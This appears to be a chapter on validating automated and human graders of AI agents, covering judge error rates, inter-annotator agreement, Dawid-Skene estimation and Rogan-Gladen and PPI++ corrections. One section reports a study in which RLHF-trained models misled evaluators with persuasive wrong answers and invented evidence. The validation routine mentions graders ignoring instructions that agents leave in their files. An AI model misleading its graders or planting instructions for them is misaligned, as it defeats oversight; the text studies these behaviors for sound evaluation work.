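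Some evaluators ask a language model for a numerical rating and pass everything above a threshold. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that language-model judges agreed with people better on a scale of 0 to 5 than on one of 0 to 10. They compared ratings, not pass labels, but the finding is a reason to retest a threshold after changing the scale.

### Judges that inspect the result

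Giving a judge tools lets it check a claim instead of estimating how plausible it is. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 attempts at 155 tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the benchmark replayed the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state for the judge to examine. In one search task, an agent gave the wrong release date for a technical report. A judge without tools said it couldn't confirm the date, while a judge with a browser looked up the report and found the correct date.

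Models were better judges when they had tools. GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. A judge that passed everything would score about 67 if half the attempts had succeeded. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on one set of database tasks. The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, which was higher than GPT-5 mini's score with them. Allowing more interactions with the environment improved the results, but more reasoning did not consistently help.

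The coding benchmark in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-6 Sol, as its grader. Experienced engineers wrote 1,287 criteria for its 60 tasks. After the agent stops, a program records the agent's transcript and changes, and for 44 of the tasks it also runs tests or other automatic checks. GPT-6 Sol reads this material, inspects and runs the code, and for some tasks opens the application in a browser. It judges each criterion separately and cites its evidence. Test results are only part of that evidence, so an attempt can fail even if the tests pass.

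Heiner and colleagues tested whether models could do this job by comparing three of them with engineers on 293 criterion verdicts from five tasks. Each model agreed with the reference engineer on 85% or 86% of the verdicts, and a second engineer agreed on 85%. However, when all three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before giving their own, which could have raised all these figures. GPT-6 Sol, which produced the published scores, was not one of the three models.

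Graders with similar agreement on criteria could still differ in how they judged whole attempts. The engineers and models also chose the better attempt in each of 15 pairs. The second engineer and Gemini 4 Argon each matched the reference engineer on 14 pairs, but GPT-6 Astra matched on only 9. With so few pairs, the size of that difference is very uncertain.

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement. Its benchmark has 600 professional assignments, with checklists that average 26.9 items. A judge based on DeepSeek V4 Flash checks each item against evidence in the submitted files and the state of the simulated applications. On a validation sample, the judge agreed with human labels on 96.86% of the items.

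But agreement on items doesn't give the judge's error rate on assignments, which is what affects the score, because an assignment passes only if the judge accepts every item. If the judge wrongly rejected 3.14% of satisfied items, independently of one another, a perfect submission with 26.9 items would pass only 0.9686^26.9, or 42%, of the time. To pass 95% of such submissions, the judge would have to accept 99.8% of satisfied items. The real judge must pass more perfect submissions than this calculation predicts, because Claude Opus 5 passed 79% of the first assignments. Those have shorter checklists, but the same calculation with 20 items allows only 53%. The judge's errors probably cluster in a few submissions or fall mainly on unsatisfied items.

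### Finding known errors

Judge models have improved rapidly at finding errors in written work. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured this with CRED, a benchmark based on a classification of errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found roughly 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on papers with a single error.

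A paper with an error resembles a failed attempt, so this detection rate, or recall, resembles a grader's specificity. But it applies only to the kinds of error in the benchmark. If half of an agent's real failures are of those kinds, and the judge catches 99% of them but only 40% of the others, its specificity on real attempts is about 70%. Some failures may also be undetectable from what the judge reads. For example, a customer-service conversation may not show that a refund is missing, whereas a paper may include the figures that contradict its conclusion.

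Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a judge could reach 100% recall by reporting an error in every paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used expert reviewers to evaluate precision separately, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5. Precision doesn't give the rate of false alarms on sound work either, because precision also depends on how many of the papers contain errors.

Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error. This matters less for a pass or fail verdict, since finding any one error is enough to fail the work. The models' poorly calibrated confidence scores are a bigger problem for evaluators, who could not rely on them to decide which papers could go without human review.

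### Separating the agent's errors from the grader's

A low score can mean that the agent gave wrong answers or that the grader failed to recognize right ones. *Grading the Grader*, by Tian Zheng and Kai-Tai Hsu, separated these two causes on 153 data-analysis tasks, each with a single number as its answer.

They first ran LAMBDA, an agent that writes and runs analysis code, on every task. LAMBDA tends to end with suggestions for further work, which can make the answer hard to pick out from other numbers. When the software couldn't find a clear answer, it sent up to two follow-up messages asking for only the number.

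The researchers then graded the same outputs in three ways. The simplest program took the last number in the output. A second program looked for the passage that shared the most words with the question, extracted the numbers there and accepted the closest one if it was within 2% of the correct answer. When that failed, GPT-4o mini read the whole output, identified the intended answer and accepted it if it was within 3%.

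Finally, one person read the full record of every task and applied the same 3% rule. The agent's answer was right on 72 tasks and wrong on 81.

| Grader | Correct answers passed, of 72 | Wrong answers passed, of 81 | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 19 | 0 | 12% |
| Passage matching | 62 | 0 | 41% |
| Passage matching, then judge model | 70 | 0 | 46% |
| Human reader | 72 | 0 | 47% |

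The agent's 81 wrong answers are the same in every row, while the grader's errors fell from 53 to 10 to 2. Someone who saw only the first score might have spent months improving the agent's statistics when the main fault was in the program that read its answers.

One task asked for the probability that a borrower owned a home or had a mortgage. The agent printed the correct answer, 0.61, along with part of a large table. The passage-matching program picked out the number 2 from an instruction to round to two decimal places, so it marked the attempt as failed. GPT-4o mini found 0.61 and marked the attempt as passed.

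Some failures can't be clearly attributed to either the agent or the grader. Without the follow-up messages, even the judge model found only 25 of the 72 correct answers, mostly because the agent hadn't yet stated one clearly. That counts as the agent's error only if the task includes giving a clear answer. In another case, the agent reported a one-sided p-value of 0.006, while the answer key had the two-sided value, 0.012. Comparing the two numbers can't show whether the agent misunderstood the question or made a defensible choice.

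The judge's task was easier here than in the studies of web and customer-service agents, because it was given the correct answer and only had to find the agent's answer. The human reader could also see the automatic grades during an initial review of short excerpts, which may have raised the agreement. The judge passed none of the 81 wrong answers, but the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 4%.

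### A validation routine

The following routine adds checks specific to judge models to the audit procedure described earlier.

1. Fix everything that can affect the verdict before the final test: the model version, the prompt, the rubric, any reference answer, the tools and the rule that turns the output into a pass or fail.

2. For each criterion, write down what evidence would settle it and give the judge access to that evidence. For a refund, this means the payment record. If the judge can't have access, send the criterion to a person or limit the claim to what the transcript can show.

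3. Draw the audit sample from every model that the evaluation will compare, and have a second person label some of the same attempts. A second annotator agreed with the first on only 89% of the attempts checked in the study by Lù and colleagues, so some apparent judge errors may be human ones.

4. Use one part of the labeled sample to improve the prompt and keep the rest for the final measurement. Put all attempts at the same task in the same part. Otherwise the prompt may fit the tasks it was tuned on and do worse on new ones.

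5. Count false passes and false fails on whole attempts, not only on individual criteria, and report them separately for each model and level of difficulty.

6. Build a separate set of difficult cases: false claims of success, nearly complete work, and valid solutions that take an unusual route. Leave these out of the estimated error rates.

7. Change the wording without changing the work. Rewrite the closing messages of some failed attempts to sound confident, and those of some successful attempts to sound doubtful. Verdicts on the outcome should stay the same. If they change, remove the closing message or require the judge to cite evidence from the environment, then test again.

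8. Grade some attempts several times, and grade them with a judge from another developer too. Have a person read the cases where the verdicts differ.

9. If the judge can run code or open files, protect it from the agent's leftovers. Heiner and colleagues stop any processes that the agent left running, ignore instructions it left in its files, and copy in the grading criteria only after it has finished.

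10. Keep the labeled attempts and rerun the judge on them whenever its model version, prompt or tools change. When a new agent enters the evaluation, label a fresh sample of its attempts.

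## Checking human graders

Audits of judge models usually treat human labels as the truth, because people can judge things that no program can check, such as whether a report would satisfy a client. If a verified outcome is available, an evaluator should use that as the reference instead and test the human graders against it as well as the judge model. Human labels are also a poor reference when qualified graders disagree, at least until the evaluator knows why.

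### Slips, missing expertise and loose criteria

Some disagreements come from slips. A reviewer skips a file, misreads a figure or clicks the wrong button, and would give a different label on a second look. Reviewers mostly make these errors on different attempts, so extra labels tend to cancel them out.

A reviewer who lacks the expertise or time to see a fault will miss it on a second look too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and a group of lay people rated chatbots' emotional support. On a scale for how well a reply soothed the user, the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, but the average lay and expert ratings agreed at only 0.53. On another scale, called Endorse, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40, so more expertise would probably not have settled those cases.

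Human graders sometimes disagree because the criterion permits more than one answer. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that researchers too often treat all disagreement as noise, although some items have several plausible labels. Loosely defined labels can also cause disagreement. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) asked human readers to classify research questions with labels such as "answered" and "not addressed". They gave the same label less than half the time, with a kappa of 0.17. Two leading models from different companies agreed on 67 of 90 items, but that doesn't show that they were right. The study concluded that it needed fewer labels, defined by conditions a reader can check, and a minimum level of human agreement before it scored any judge against people.

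When two reviewers disagree, an evaluator can often find the cause by showing each reviewer the other's reasons. A reviewer who made a mistake will usually change the label at once. If both reviewers accept the same facts and still disagree, the criterion needs rewriting.

### Agreement on professional and agentic work

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

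The researchers counted two matching choices as 1, a tie against a preference as 0.5, and opposite preferences as 0. On this measure, agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. They also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader could not handle reliably.

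Both kinds of agreement were highest for weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weaker work is easier to tell apart from the professional's and wins less often. The low win rate raises agreement by itself. If experts prefer the professional's work in 90% of comparisons, two experts choosing independently would agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% if the model won half. So expert agreement will tend to fall as models catch up with professionals, even if the experts are just as careful.

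*FFE-Hallu* (2026), a study of Persian idioms and proverbs, also claims that annotators agree less about stronger models, whose errors are more plausible. Its figures are mixed. Annotators gave the same label slightly less often for GPT-4.1 than for Qwen3-235B, which fabricated more (91.5% vs. 94.0%), but kappa was much higher for GPT-4.1 (0.84 vs. 0.58).

Agreement on agents' behavior can be equally hard to interpret. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded agent sessions just before the agent behaved badly and asked other models for the next step. In one kind of case, the model should read an error log before retrying a failed job. Three judge models scored each response from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 4 counted as a pass. Two annotators also scored each response, without seeing the judges' scores or the model's name.

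The judge panel's pass or fail verdicts on 84 responses agreed with the annotators' verdicts 81.0% of the time, the same rate at which the two annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators passed only 16.7% of responses, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 between the panel and the annotators and 0.31 between the two annotators.

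The published rates imply that both annotators passed 6 responses, both failed 62, and they split on the other 16. When one annotator passed a response, the other was more likely to fail it than to pass it. The sample also excluded another 16 cases that at least one annotator had not accepted as a valid test, which probably removed some of the most ambiguous ones. The annotators complained mainly that the rubrics' boundaries between adjacent scores were unclear. Min and colleagues take the result as support for automated grading. It does show that the panel agreed with a person about as well as another person did, but the two people did not agree very closely.

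Agreement can be lower still for open-ended advice. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated answers to management questions. The average rank correlation between pairs of experts was 0.158, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A grader can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, although many researchers assume otherwise. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert is right 82% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). A perfect grader would agree with each expert 82% of the time.

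GDPval's grader agreed with individual experts 65.7% of the time, which under the same assumptions would make it right about 74% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, since some of GDPval's comparisons may have no right answer. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) explains that researchers can observe how often annotators agree, but not how often they are right.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the effect with simulated annotators. Two annotators followed the same rule, which gave only the probability of each label, so they often labeled the same item differently. A program trained on their labels learned which label was more likely for each item and chose it every time. It agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at 0.16. In further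 simulations, the program's agreement with the annotators could fall below their agreement with each other if it lacked information they had used.

Real judge models also sometimes agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared research reports written by AI systems. A judge model matched 68% of the individual expert judgments, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

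Part of such an advantage can come from how researchers build the reference. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts checked runs by teams of AI agents for invented values. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.398, but the automated judge agreed with their majority vote at 0.707. A majority vote contains fewer slips than one person's labels, so it is easier to match. *What Users Cannot See* warns that such a gap does not mean the judge outperformed the people. A fairer test would compare both the judge and each expert with the majority vote of the other three experts.

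How good an automated judge looks can depend heavily on the reference it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Adding experts makes it easier to match at least one of them, so the 83% is weak evidence of accuracy.

### An experiment with convincing errors

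Extra reviewers help less when most of them miss the same errors in a model's work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a common training method makes such errors more frequent. That method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people would approve of, usually as predicted by a second model. A model could therefore gain reward for wrong answers that seem right.

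The researchers trained two small models, each for a different task. In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write test cases and run the program. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

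The reference labels came from slower or more thorough checks. Three to five people working without a time limit determined the correct answer to each reading question, and each programming problem had 34 tests on average. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the model's outputs on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | False passes before RLHF | False passes after RLHF |
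|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first of these setups, the evaluators' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than chance.

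The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Before training, a wrong program typically failed a student's first test, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests and were harder to read. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented or selective evidence.

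Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The setup had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The models that calculated the rewards did not see the passage at all, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The setup had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

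Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences, this time with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not rerun the other two setups or the human study. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, but their paper had not mentioned it.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised both satisfaction ratings and the frequency of misleading language, but it did not retest whether people accept more wrong answers. The false-pass rates measured by Wen and colleagues are still useful because they show how much reviewers' specificity can depend on which model's errors they see. For programs, specificity fell from about 70% to 52%. As with judge models, an evaluator should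 therefore measure reviewers' error rates on the model under evaluation.

### What each remedy fixes

Blinding protects labels from a reviewer's expectations, but it doesn't help a reviewer notice faults they would otherwise miss. It is also hard to do completely. The GDPval researchers removed model names from the file names, but the text could still identify the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. An evaluator can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which model did the work and checking whether they do better than chance.

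Evaluators can measure reviewer error directly by mixing in attempts already verified as good or bad and counting how many each reviewer gets wrong. METR's study used merged patches as known-good items, and maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Known-bad items should come from the model under evaluation, since crude planted errors would make reviewers look better than they are. A small number of items gives only a rough error rate. If a reviewer passes 4 of 20 known-bad attempts, the true false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

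Using several reviewers reduces the effect of individual slips. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro. Evaluators who worry most about false passes can instead keep the lower of two scores, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) did, but this increases false fails. If two reviewers each independently pass 90% of successes and 20% of failures, requiring both to pass an attempt means that only 4% of failures pass, but also only 81% of successes.

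In adjudication, another qualified person examines the evidence and decides the label when reviewers disagree. This corrects slips and can supply missing expertise, but the adjudicator never sees errors on which the reviewers agree. For example, two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 32% of attempts and both be wrong on 4%. Even a perfect adjudicator would miss that 4%, so a random sample of the agreed labels should go to adjudication too.

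Leaving out unresolved cases can make a grader look more accurate than it is. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, compared a judge model with a human consensus on 290 decisions about individual criteria. Twelve decisions had no reference label, and the judge matched the consensus on 250 of the other 278, or 89.9%. The rate for all 290 could be anywhere from 86%, if the judge was wrong on all twelve, to 90%, if it was right on all of them. This range would be much wider for work on which people often disagree.

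Adjudication can't identify a single right answer if the criterion allows several. The evaluator can accept any defensible answer, report how the reviewers' votes split, or tighten the criterion. *Continual Learning Exam* tightens its criteria in advance by specifying one expected outcome for each and the evidence needed to verify it.

A reviewer who can run a program still has to choose inputs that expose its errors. The students in the programming experiment could run the code and still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Giving them a thorough set of tests would probably have helped more than asking each student to write a few. More time should help when a reviewer has to read a long document or trace a calculation, but Wen and colleagues used only one time limit per task, so their results don't show how much it helps. GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison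 and still often disagreed, perhaps because they valued different things.

### Estimating error without reference labels

Sometimes an evaluator has labels from several reviewers and nothing more reliable to compare them with. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for this situation in medicine, where several doctors may record different answers for one patient and nobody knows the true one. The method estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the raters.

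A simplified example shows how this is possible. Three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cara, label the same attempts. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of them, Ana and Cara on 66%, and Ben and Cara on 62%. Assume that each is equally accurate on successes and failures, and that they err independently. Two reviewers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which can be rearranged as

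2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The left side is 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.32 for Ana and Cara, and 0.24 for Ben and Cara. Multiplying Ana's two values and dividing by the remaining one leaves only her accuracy:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and Ana is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara. With only two reviewers, there would be one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies, so the calculation would not work.

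The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the three accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. The labels fit both solutions equally well, so to choose between them an evaluator has to assume that the reviewers are mostly better than guessing, or use a similar rule. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority votes.

The full method estimates each rater's rates of false passes and false fails, along with the true success rate. According to Toloka's software documentation, it uses the current error rates to estimate the probability that each attempt succeeded, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

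The resulting probabilities can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that works as follows for pass labels. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed, and three reviewers have these rates:

| Reviewer | Successes passed | Failures passed | Label on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Pass |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Pass |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Fail |

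The chance that an attempt succeeds and receives these labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The chance that it fails and receives them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Given these labels, the probability that the attempt succeeded is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three reviewers passed it.

Multiplying the rates in this way is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true outcome. If raters share errors, the calculation can rank the best rater last. Suppose that Ana is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Cara are each right 80% of the time and always give the same label because they misread the criterion in the same way. They now agree with each other on 100% of attempts and with Ana on 74%. The calculation then gives an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Cara and 74% for Ana.

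Real raters rarely overlap so completely, but they often share some errors. Passonneau and Carpenter mention annotators who all tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names in a text. The problem can be severe for panels of judge models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The study estimated that together the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without the independence assumption, the labels can only narrow the error rates to a range.

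Comparing grades with verified outcomes for some of the attempts can expose mistakes that graders share. In the example with Ben and Cara, 50 verified attempts would reveal about ten errors by each, although the method estimated that they made none.

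## Correcting a pass rate and comparing models

An audit measures a grader's errors on one set of attempts. Evaluators often want to apply the result to other attempts, such as next month's test runs, without labeling a new sample. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a short formula turns the new raw pass rate into an estimate of the true success rate. The formula is riskier for comparing two models, because a small difference in the grader's error rates on the two models can look like a difference in ability.

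### From the raw pass rate to the true success rate

Passes come from two groups of attempts. A share t of all attempts truly succeed, and the grader passes a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. The remaining share, 1 − t, fail, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction of these equal to 1 minus its specificity. Adding the two groups gives the raw pass rate p:

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

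Solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* with a judge model that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so the first equation becomes p = 0.3 + 0.6t.

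| True success rate | Raw pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 25% | 45% | +20 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

A raw score of 60% therefore means the model succeeded about half the time. Raw scores are too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. At 75%, false passes (0.25 × 0.3) and false fails (0.75 × 0.1) each make up 7.5% of attempts and cancel out.

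With these error rates, the raw pass rate should stay between 30% and 90%, apart from chance variation. A raw score of 95% would give a corrected rate of 108%. Software usually caps such a result at 100%, but a result far outside the possible range suggests that the error rates don't apply to these attempts.

### The confidence interval

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

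[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

The first term is the chance variation in the raw pass rate over n test attempts. The second is the uncertainty in specificity, which is estimated from m₀ audited attempts that truly failed, and it matters most when the model often fails. The third is the uncertainty in sensitivity, which is estimated from m₁ true successes, and it matters most when the model often succeeds. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms. A J of 0.6 multiplies the variance by about 3, and a J of 0.3 multiplies it by about 11.

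Suppose the grader above passed 600 of 1,000 attempts, and the audit covered 100 failures and 100 successes. The three terms are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.00275, so the standard error is 5.2 points and the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 10.3 points. An interval based on the raw score would run from 57% to 63% and miss the true rate. About three quarters of the variance comes from the audit, so even an unlimited number of test attempts would narrow the interval only to plus or minus 8.9 points.

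For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each audited group, adjust the test results in a similar way and shift the interval's center slightly. In this example, these changes move the ends of the interval by less than half a point. They also ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 test attempts and 200 labels per simulation. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the raw intervals almost never did, except at a few of those rates.

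Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels, split equally between successes and failures, bring the full width of the interval below 10 points. Their example uses the same judge, an unlimited test set and a raw pass rate of 30%. But for this example, their formula gives a width of about 13 points with 200 labels, and getting below 10 takes about 180 of each kind. The example is also unusually easy, because a raw 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero, and cutting the interval off at zero removes more than half of it. With a raw pass rate of 60%, getting below 10 points takes about 320 labels of each kind.

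Splitting the labels unevenly between successes and failures can reduce these numbers. Lee and colleagues propose a pilot audit of ten successes and ten failures to get rough error rates, then a rule that uses those rates to divide the remaining labels. For the raw rate of 30%, the rule gives about four failures per success.

An evaluator could also ignore the grader and average the human labels. With 200 randomly chosen attempts and a true rate of 50%, the interval would be plus or minus 6.9 points, which is narrower than the correction gives with unlimited grader verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to give a narrower interval than the human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%. If both are 90%, it does so for true rates between 17% and 83%.

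Lee and colleagues checked seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to give a better estimate than the labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark. The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore most useful when the error rates come from an earlier audit and the new attempts have few or no labels.

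### Prediction-powered inference

When people have labeled a random sample of the attempts in question, prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of those labels. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust for an unrepresentative draw. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed an improved version, which for a pass rate is

estimate = human pass rate in the audit sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other attempts − grader's pass rate in the audit sample)

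Suppose people judge 48% of 200 audited attempts successful, while the grader passes 57% of those 200 and 60% of the other 1,000. The audit sample probably contains slightly too many failures, so the estimate should go up. Multiplying the 3-point difference between the grader's pass rates by a λ of 0.52 raises the estimate by 1.6 points, to 49.6%. The grader's general leniency raises both of its pass rates, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

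The weight λ reflects how much the grader's verdicts reveal about success. With a λ of 0, the estimate is just the average of the human labels, and with a λ of 1 it is the original PPI. PPI++ calculates the best value from the data:

λ = covariance of labels and verdicts / [(1 + n/N) × variance of verdicts]

Here n is the number of labeled attempts and N is the number of unlabeled attempts. If the verdicts are unrelated to success, the covariance is close to zero, and so is λ. In large samples, PPI++ is therefore never less precise than using the labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that PPI stays valid even when nobody knows how the grader errs.

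The table compares the methods for the same judge at a true pass rate of 50%, with 1,000 attempts graded by the judge alone and another 200, chosen at random, graded by both the judge and people.

| Method | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.3 |
| PPI | 6.8 |
| PPI++ | 5.7 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains this order by proving that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labeled attempts are a random subset. It also shows that, for pass or fail labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible in this setting. With that λ, PPI++ amounts to weighting the success rates among audited passes and audited fails by how common each verdict is, much like the worked audit earlier.

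The gain over human labels alone may still be small. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) attributes small gains in practice to predictions that are accurate for some kinds of cases and poor for others.

### When the audited attempts differ from the test attempts

PPI++ requires the audited attempts to be a random sample of the same kind of attempts as those in the test set. Rogan–Gladen allows the true success rate to differ between the audited attempts and the test set, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

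Suppose the audit covered an older model that succeeds 25% of the time, and the new model succeeds 50%. The judge from the earlier example passes 45% of the old model's attempts and 60% of the new one's. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 50%. PPI gives 40% because it subtracts the 20-point excess seen in the audit. PPI++ gives about 32% because it starts from the old model's success rate and only partly adjusts it. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that fixed the true test rate at 50% and varied the audited rate from 25% to 75%.

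Rogan–Gladen gives the wrong pass rate when the grader's error rates change. If the new model's mistakes are more convincing and the judge's specificity on them drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the judge passes 70% of its attempts. Correcting with the old error rates then gives 67%, although the true rate is still 50%.

If the change has a known source, such as longer answers, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups. Neither approach corrects for a difference that nobody thought to measure.

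### Why comparing models is harder

If a grader had the same error rates for every model, an evaluator could label one model's attempts, calculate J, and divide the raw gap between any two models by J. This practice, called shared calibration, halves the labeling needed to compare two models.

But one model's work may be easier to grade. Suppose that model A truly succeeds 70% of the time and model B 75%, that J is 0.05 higher for B, and that sensitivity equals specificity for each model. The evaluator measures J only on A and uses it to correct both pass rates. If J is 0.80 for A, the corrected gap is 6.6 points instead of the true 5. If J is 0.30 for A, the corrected gap is 9.2 points. The same difference in J has a larger effect in the second case because the correction divides by a smaller J.

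Fiedler shows that switching methods doesn't avoid this division. With labels from only one model, PPI++ can give an unbiased estimate for another model only if λ equals 1/J, and PPI++ is then identical to Rogan–Gladen.

In simulations with a true gap of 5 points between two models, Fiedler set J to 0.3 for the first model and gradually raised it for the second. Once the difference in J reached 0.3, shared calibration estimated the gap less accurately than the raw scores did, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with labels from both models remained comparatively stable.

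High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a judge with 95% agreement could overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5. In the worst case, the judge could correctly rank two models only if their true scores differed by more than 10 points.

The ranking can reverse completely when the judge is a weaker model whose answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two newer models answer 85% and 90% correctly, including every question the judge gets right. The newer models' wrong answers all match the judge's, so they agree with it on 95% and 90% of the questions respectively, and the better model gets the lower score.

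### The MMLU-Pro comparisons

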